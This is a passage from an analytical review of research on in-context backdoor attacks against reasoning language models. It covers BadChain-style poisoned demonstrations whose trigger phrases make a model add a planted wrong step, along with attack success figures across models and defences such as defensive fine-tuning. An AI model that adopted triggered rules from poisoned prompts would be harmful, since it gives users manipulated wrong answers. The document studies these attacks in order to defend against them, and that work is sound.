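These results don't clearly show that better reasoning brings more susceptibility, because the training often failed to improve reasoning. Ordinary accuracy rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four, and ASR rose in three of the four cases in each group. Qwen3's ASR on GSM8K rose from 62.8% to 72.9% while its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 84.3%. The training seems to have made the models follow the demonstrations more closely for some reason other than greater skill. Some of the increases are also tiny.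 Qwen3's increase on Letter amounts to two of the 150 test questions. Xue and colleagues describe the effects of reinforcement learning as unstable from run to run.

### Similar rates across a large gap in ability

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) compared models that differ far more in accuracy. Llama-2 13B, an old chat model, solved 43% of the problems in the clean test, which apparently used GSM8K. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 94%, and Qwen3 14B solved 98%.

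| Model | Accuracy without attack | ASR | ASRt | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 43.4% | 83.7% | 78.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 7.8% |

Although accuracy more than doubles from the weakest model to the strongest, the attack success rate changes by only three points, and GPT-OSS has a lower rate than Llama-2. Truong and Le repeat the claim in their introduction that more powerful models are more vulnerable, but these figures neither show this nor rule out a modest trend. The undefended rate for GPT-OSS is 81.9% in this comparison but between 86.7% and 90.4% elsewhere in the paper, depending on the dataset. That discrepancy is as large as the range across all three models.

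The prompts may also have made the attack too easy to reveal a difference. Each example of the attack that Truong and Le print contains only one demonstration, which is poisoned. Like the GSM8K prompts in the tests by Li and colleagues, such a prompt doesn't show the model how to treat a question without the trigger. But a single demonstration does not always produce high rates. When Guo and colleagues tested BadChain with one demonstration and a trigger phrase that Truong and Le also used, its ASRt was only 10%.

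Llama-2's ASRt of 78.5% is odd. The attacker's answer depends on the correct one, so a model that solves 43% of the problems should not reach the attacker's answer on many more than 43%. The sum of ASRt and the share of correct answers under attack is 90.5% for GPT-OSS and 91.1% for Qwen3, both a little below their normal accuracy, but 86.6% for Llama-2, twice its normal accuracy.

The appendix offers a possible explanation, because Truong and Le say there that they derived the target from the poisoned chain of thought. If this means the chain that the model itself wrote, a model that got 50 instead of 60 and multiplied its 50 correctly would count as a success. ASRt would then measure whether the model carried out the extra step consistently, regardless of whether it solved the problem. But the paper also tests a backdoor that the attacker plants by fine-tuning, and in that test Llama-2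 had an ASR of 83.8% and an ASRt of only 15.1%. Under the same scoring, Llama-2 would have to have written the extra step and then usually failed to complete it. Neither reading fits both results, so the ASRt figures are best left out of the comparison.

The defence has a much larger effect than any difference between the models, and about 1,000 training examples were enough to produce it. Truong and Le fine-tuned each model on poisoned prompts paired with answers that point out the suspicious step, ignore it and solve the problem normally. They mixed in clean examples to prevent false alarms. They then trained each model to prefer the careful answer to a poisoned one, and the ordinary answer to a needless warning.

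Afterwards, the ASR was below 1% for every model on every dataset. Accuracy on clean questions fell by about one or two points, and the models wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of those questions. The ASR of Qwen3, the best reasoner of the three, fell from 86.7% to less than 1%, and it still solved 96.8% of the clean problems. A model can therefore reason well without being susceptible if it has been trained to reject this kind of demonstration.

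It is less certain how far the protection extends. Truong and Le say they tested it with triggers absent from the training data, but they list both test triggers as examples when describing that data. There is stronger evidence that the protection extends to other types of question, since models trained only on arithmetic still recognised the poisoned step in multiple-choice questions more than 92% of the time.

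Xue and colleagues had much less success with their own defence, which used reinforcement learning to reward models for both answering correctly and flagging suspicious steps. It lowered mean ASR only from 75% to 73% for Qwen3 and from 36% to 34% for the distilled model, but from 59% to 41% for Llama-3.1. The content of the extra training evidently matters. When Truong and Le fine-tuned GPT-OSS on clean problems alone, it became slightly more accurate, but its ASR rose by one to three percentage points.

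### Commercial models

Guo and colleagues base their claim about stronger models on their own attack, DarkMind, which they tested on GPT-3.5, Llama-3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the two commonsense datasets, CSQA and StrategyQA, the average ASRt was 26% for GPT-3.5, 30% for Llama-3, and 68% to 72% for the other three. They interpret this as a link between capability and vulnerability.

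Guo and colleagues found a large difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that accuracy alone does not explain. On CSQA, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly without an attack and GPT-4o answered 73%, but their ASRts were 17% and 67%. GPT-3.5 usually noticed the trigger but then failed to carry out the rule. On a measure of how reliably each model recognised the trigger, which counted both misses and false alarms, GPT-3.5 averaged 89 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 90.

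However, DarkMind is not an in-context backdoor in the sense used here, because the attacker writes the rule into a customised chatbot's instructions and the model does not have to infer it from demonstrations. The results suggest that stronger models are better at following a conditional instruction, which is a different skill from inferring a hidden pattern from examples. They also give little sign that reasoning training adds much, since o1's mean ASRt was only four points higher than that of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

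A brief search of 2026 papers found no BadChain-style test of that year's leading commercial models. The newest models in the studies above are Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, open models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters. Applying the trend to the most capable systems now in use therefore means extrapolating from smaller or older models.

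## Why might stronger reasoning raise or lower susceptibility?

Being good at arithmetic gives a model no obvious reason to follow a planted rule such as multiplying its answer by 2.1. If stronger models do follow planted rules more often, the cause is probably another ability that improves with strength, most likely learning from demonstrations. But a model that understands a problem well may notice that the planted step makes no sense, which would make it less susceptible.

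### Learning rules that contradict prior knowledge

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested whether models can follow demonstrations that contradict what they have already learned. On tasks such as SST-2, the researchers reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, and scored the model's answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the reversal keeps its normal accuracy. One whose answers become random drops to about 50%, and one that learns the reversed labels drops well below that.

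With 16 demonstrations per class and every label reversed, small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed at or above 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its normal answers, so it reversed roughly five in six. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. PaLM's three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) offer the fairest comparison because they had the same training data and differ only in size.

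The researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale, but their evidence on size is less clear. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%. They grouped it with the "small" models because it behaved like them, which makes the conclusion partly circular. OpenAI has also never published the size of text-davinci-002.

Later results are mixed on whether small models can learn reversed labels from demonstrations. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1 8B eight demonstrations from SST-2. It scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4%, about chance, with reversed ones, so it did not learn the reversal. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks.

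Some apparent effects of model size come from how researchers measure them. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight demonstrations that were all labeled "cat" and then described a dog. The six models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, each answered correctly at most 12% of the time. Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models, but measures it as the drop from normal accuracy. Pythia 1B fell from 56% to 0% and Qwen3 8B from 86% to 0%. Both followed the misleading labels completely, and the drop was larger for Qwen3 8B because its normal accuracy was higher.

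Xiang and colleagues designed BadChain with the flipped-label results in mind, but the two setups are only loosely similar. A flipped-label prompt has no trigger, since its rule applies to every question. BadChain's rule also leaves the ordinary solution intact, so the model doesn't have to unlearn any arithmetic.

In this respect BadChain is closer to another test by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". The model then has no prior knowledge to override and has to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. Larger models did better on this test too, and gained more from extra demonstrations.

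Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below 50% accuracy with reversed labels, so it was worse than PaLM at overriding what it knew. The researchers infer that tuning strengthened both the model's ability to learn new mappings and its reliance on prior knowledge, but strengthened the reliance more. However, text-davinci-002, which comes from a family that OpenAI also trained to follow instructions, reversed its answers more than any PaLM model did.

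We can't predict from these results how instruction tuning would affect an in-context backdoor. Tuning might help a model learn what a nonsense trigger stands for, since the trigger has no prior meaning, but it might equally make the model less likely to give the attacker's answer, which contradicts what the model learned in training.

### What the extra step contributes

BadChain's demonstrations include an extra reasoning step that gives a reason for the wrong answer, which a reversed label does not provide. Xiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 GSM8K questions containing the trigger phrase and also asked it to interpret the phrase. When the demonstrations contained the extra step, GPT-4 usually wrote that the phrase called for a multiplication that would not normally apply. When they contained only the trigger and a wrong answer, it wrote that the phrase "does not seem to have any significant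 role in the questions". It also wrote that some answers had changed, but it found no consistent pattern.

The researchers then tried two defences, one that shuffles the order of the reasoning steps within each demonstration and another that shuffles all the words in those steps. The table gives GPT-4's results with the non-word trigger. The clean accuracy figures come from prompts with no poisoned demonstrations, so they measure only how much the shuffling reduces accuracy for an ordinary user.

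| Task | ASR, no defence | ASR, steps shuffled | ASR, words shuffled | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, steps shuffled | Clean accuracy, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
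| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| Letter | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

Shuffling the words leaves the trigger and the wrong answer in place, yet the attack almost disappears on most tasks. This suggests that the attack works only when the reasoning step is intelligible. But some of the drop follows from the definition of ASR, since a scrambled demonstration contains no proper step to reproduce. The paper does not report target success rates for these defences, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 still gave the attacker's answer.

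Xiang and colleagues call both defences ineffective because they reduce accuracy. That is fair for the mathematical tasks, where shuffling the words severely reduces accuracy, but on CSQA and StrategyQA shuffling them lowered accuracy by less than four points and reduced the ASR to about 5% and 1%, respectively.

Both experiments used only GPT-4, so they help explain why BadChain works but not why it would work better on stronger models. Writing out the backdoor step takes little reasoning, since Llama2 usually wrote it out even on MATH, where it could not solve most of the problems.

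GPT-4 may also have been partly matching the layout of the prompt. When the trigger was in a different part of the question than in the demonstrations, GPT-4's ASR dropped from 97% to 10% or less on GSM8K, although it stayed near 100% on StrategyQA. If GPT-4 had learned the GSM8K rule as "multiply whenever the trigger appears", the trigger's position would not have mattered.

### A balance between two concepts

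Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, offer a mathematical account. Their "dual-learning hypothesis" is that a model infers two concepts from poisoned demonstrations, one for the real task and one for the backdoor, and that both influence its answer:

P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, θ₁) × P(θ₁ | S, x) + P(y | x, θ₂) × P(θ₂ | S, x)

Here x is the question with its trigger, S is the set of demonstrations, and y is a possible answer. The task concept is θ₁ and the backdoor concept is θ₂. P(y | x, θ₁) is the probability of answer y if the model relies entirely on the task concept, and P(θ₁ | S, x) is the weight the prompt gives that concept. The θ₂ terms are the same quantities for the backdoor concept.

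The researchers assume that a model relying on θ₁ always gives the correct answer, and that one relying on θ₂ always gives the attacker's. They define the probability of success as the attacker's answer's share of the combined probability of those two answers, and derive an upper bound on it:

probability of success ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = P(θ₁ | S) / P(θ₂ | S)

R, the "concept preference ratio", is the weight of the task concept divided by that of the backdoor concept, given the demonstrations alone. If the two weigh the same, R is 1 and the attack can succeed at most 50% of the time. If the task concept weighs four times as much, R is 4 and the limit is 20%.

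The ratio depends in turn on the demonstrations:

R ∝ [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × pᵐ × cⁿ

The term in square brackets compares how plausible the model finds each concept before it sees any demonstrations. There are m poisoned demonstrations and n clean ones. For a poisoned demonstration, p is the probability of its answer under the task concept divided by the probability under the backdoor concept. For a clean one, c is the same ratio and is assumed to be at least 1, so adding clean demonstrations should raise R and weaken the attack.

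The bound implies no trend with capability, because it has no term for a model's size or skill, and greater capability could raise or lower R. A stronger model might start with more confidence in the real task, which would raise R. It might also recognise more clearly that the poisoned answers don't fit that task, which would make p smaller and lower R.

Assuming perfect answers also removes the main difference between weak and strong models in BadChain-style tests. In Ren and colleagues' own results, Llama-2 7B included the planted step in its responses to 86.3% of triggered GSM8K questions but reached the attacker's answer on only 8.3%.

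The trigger is also a problem because it is meant to shift the balance towards the backdoor concept. R leaves out the question, so for any single question the bound holds only if the trigger does not cause that shift.

As predicted, adding clean demonstrations reduced BadChain's ASR on GSM8K, from 86.3% to 14.9% in Llama-2 7B and from 98.3% to 64.3% in Llama-3 8B. The hypothesis may also help explain why ICLAttack's ASR on SST-2 was 100% for OPT 66B but only 6.9% for GPT-3.5 and 7.2% for GPT-4o. If the demonstrations kept the correct labels of the original attack, they fit the real task and give a model that can already do that task little evidence for a different one. But the OpenAI models differ from OPT in their training as well as their ability.

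Liu disputes the broader theory behind the hypothesis, that models infer a hidden task from demonstrations much as a statistician would. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, models gave 42% to 67% of the probability to those words and less than 0.2% to the correct word. Liu argues that a statistical learner would treat such labels as uninformative. But it could also infer that the task is to answer with one of the five words, so the objection isn't decisive, though it does show how easily one can fit a "concept" to a result afterwards.

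### Can a strong model notice or ignore the rule?

Xiang and colleagues describe one case in which reasoning apparently defeated the attack. While interpreting the trigger, GPT-4 correctly calculated the planted answer as 126% but rejected it as not a legitimate value in the context. They credit this to the model's strong reasoning.

This is a single example, and such checks cannot have been common. Multiplying a whole number by 2.1 gives a fraction unless the number is a multiple of ten, so many planted answers on GSM8K must have been impossible counts of people or objects. Yet GPT-4 followed the rule on at least 97% of the questions. In the interpretation test, when GPT-4 left the step out of its answer, it had most often explained the rule correctly but then treated it as not applying. The researchers suspect that the added request made the trigger harder to recognise.

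Stronger models might also be less susceptible because they pay less attention to the worked examples in a prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without such examples on GSM8K and MATH. The examples helped weaker or older models such as Llama-2 7B, but did not improve the reasoning of strong ones such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, especially for the 72B model. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples and rely on the instructions.

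However, the models could already do what these examples showed, whereas a planted rule is new information. Newer models still use demonstrations when a task requires them. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to predict positions in an arbitrary network of fruit words. GPT-6.1-Terra, a current commercial model, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, even with its written reasoning switched off.

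Reasoning models can rely too much on demonstrations. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one being asked. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models sometimes treated the new problem as the old one and copied the steps of the demonstrated solution almost word for word. None of the demonstrations contained a trigger, but a habit of copying steps would help an attacker.

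### Evidence from trained backdoors

Studies of backdoors planted during training give some evidence for both possibilities. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that the attack on one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model succeeded 83.0% of the time with short chains of thought, 85.5% with medium ones and 87.0% with long ones. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to drift into solving a different problem. With the most poisoned data, this happened in about 64% of its chains of thought but only 14% of its final answers.

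Neither result settles the in-context case, because in both studies the rule is in the weights, so the model doesn't have to infer it from demonstrations. The increase with length is also small, and questions that produce long chains may differ in other ways from those that produce short ones.

In the study by Foerster and colleagues, the training examples paired poisoned reasoning with clean answers, so the model may have learned to ignore its own reasoning. It openly debated the planted link in only 17 of 680 cases. BadChain's demonstrations instead carry the extra step through to a wrong final answer. The Foerster study still suggests that a planted step in a reasoning model's chain of thought may not affect its answer, so ASR alone could overstate the harm.

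### Is following the rule a failure?

A company might give a model demonstrations in which every order marked "gift" has a wrapping fee added to the total. This prompt has the same structure as BadChain's, but the company would consider it a mistake if the model left out the fee. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit reasoning, describes working out a task's rule from a few demonstrations as inductive reasoning. By that standard, a model that follows a planted rule has reasoned well, even though an attacker wrote the prompt.

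Researchers have classed similar behaviour both as an ability and as a vulnerability. Jerry Wei and colleagues treated the fall in text-davinci-002's accuracy to 22.5% on reversed labels as a sign of an ability that emerges with scale. Xiang and colleagues count it as a vulnerability when poisoned demonstrations cause GPT-4 to give a wrong answer.

Whether a rising ASR counts as "inverse scaling" therefore depends on how the task is defined. As ASR rises, performance gets worse if the task is to answer the user's question correctly, but better if it is to continue the pattern in the prompt. The first definition fits a security test, because the user never chose the rule and wants the right answer. The label can still mislead if it suggests that the model has lost an ability, when it has instead begun to follow the pattern in the demonstrations more often.

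Even so, the model is partly at fault. A good assistant would question a rule that lets an irrelevant phrase turn 6 trees into 12.6, even though it could reasonably accept a wrapping fee in a shop. Defensive fine-tuning shows that models can learn to question such rules. A fair test of this defence would include honest prompts with unusual rules, to check that the model still follows them.

### Reasoning or instruction following?

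GPT-4 was better than Llama2 at both solving problems and following prompts, so BadChain's comparison cannot separate the effects of these two abilities. Several results suggest that following prompts matters more. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 followed an explicit backdoor instruction far more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, on a task that needs hardly any reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra learned its network of fruit words without writing out any reasoning.

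However, "instruction following" is too broad a term. Obeying a stated instruction, inferring an unstated rule and giving up prior knowledge are different skills, and a training method can strengthen one while weakening another. For example, the same training made Flan-PaLM better at learning new labels from demonstrations but worse at accepting reversed labels.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The version trained on long reasoning was generally less susceptible than the ordinary chat version. If reasoning were the main cause of susceptibility, the reasoning version should have been more susceptible. But the two versions were also trained differently to respond to prompts, so weaker instruction following could explain the lower rate as easily as better reasoning.
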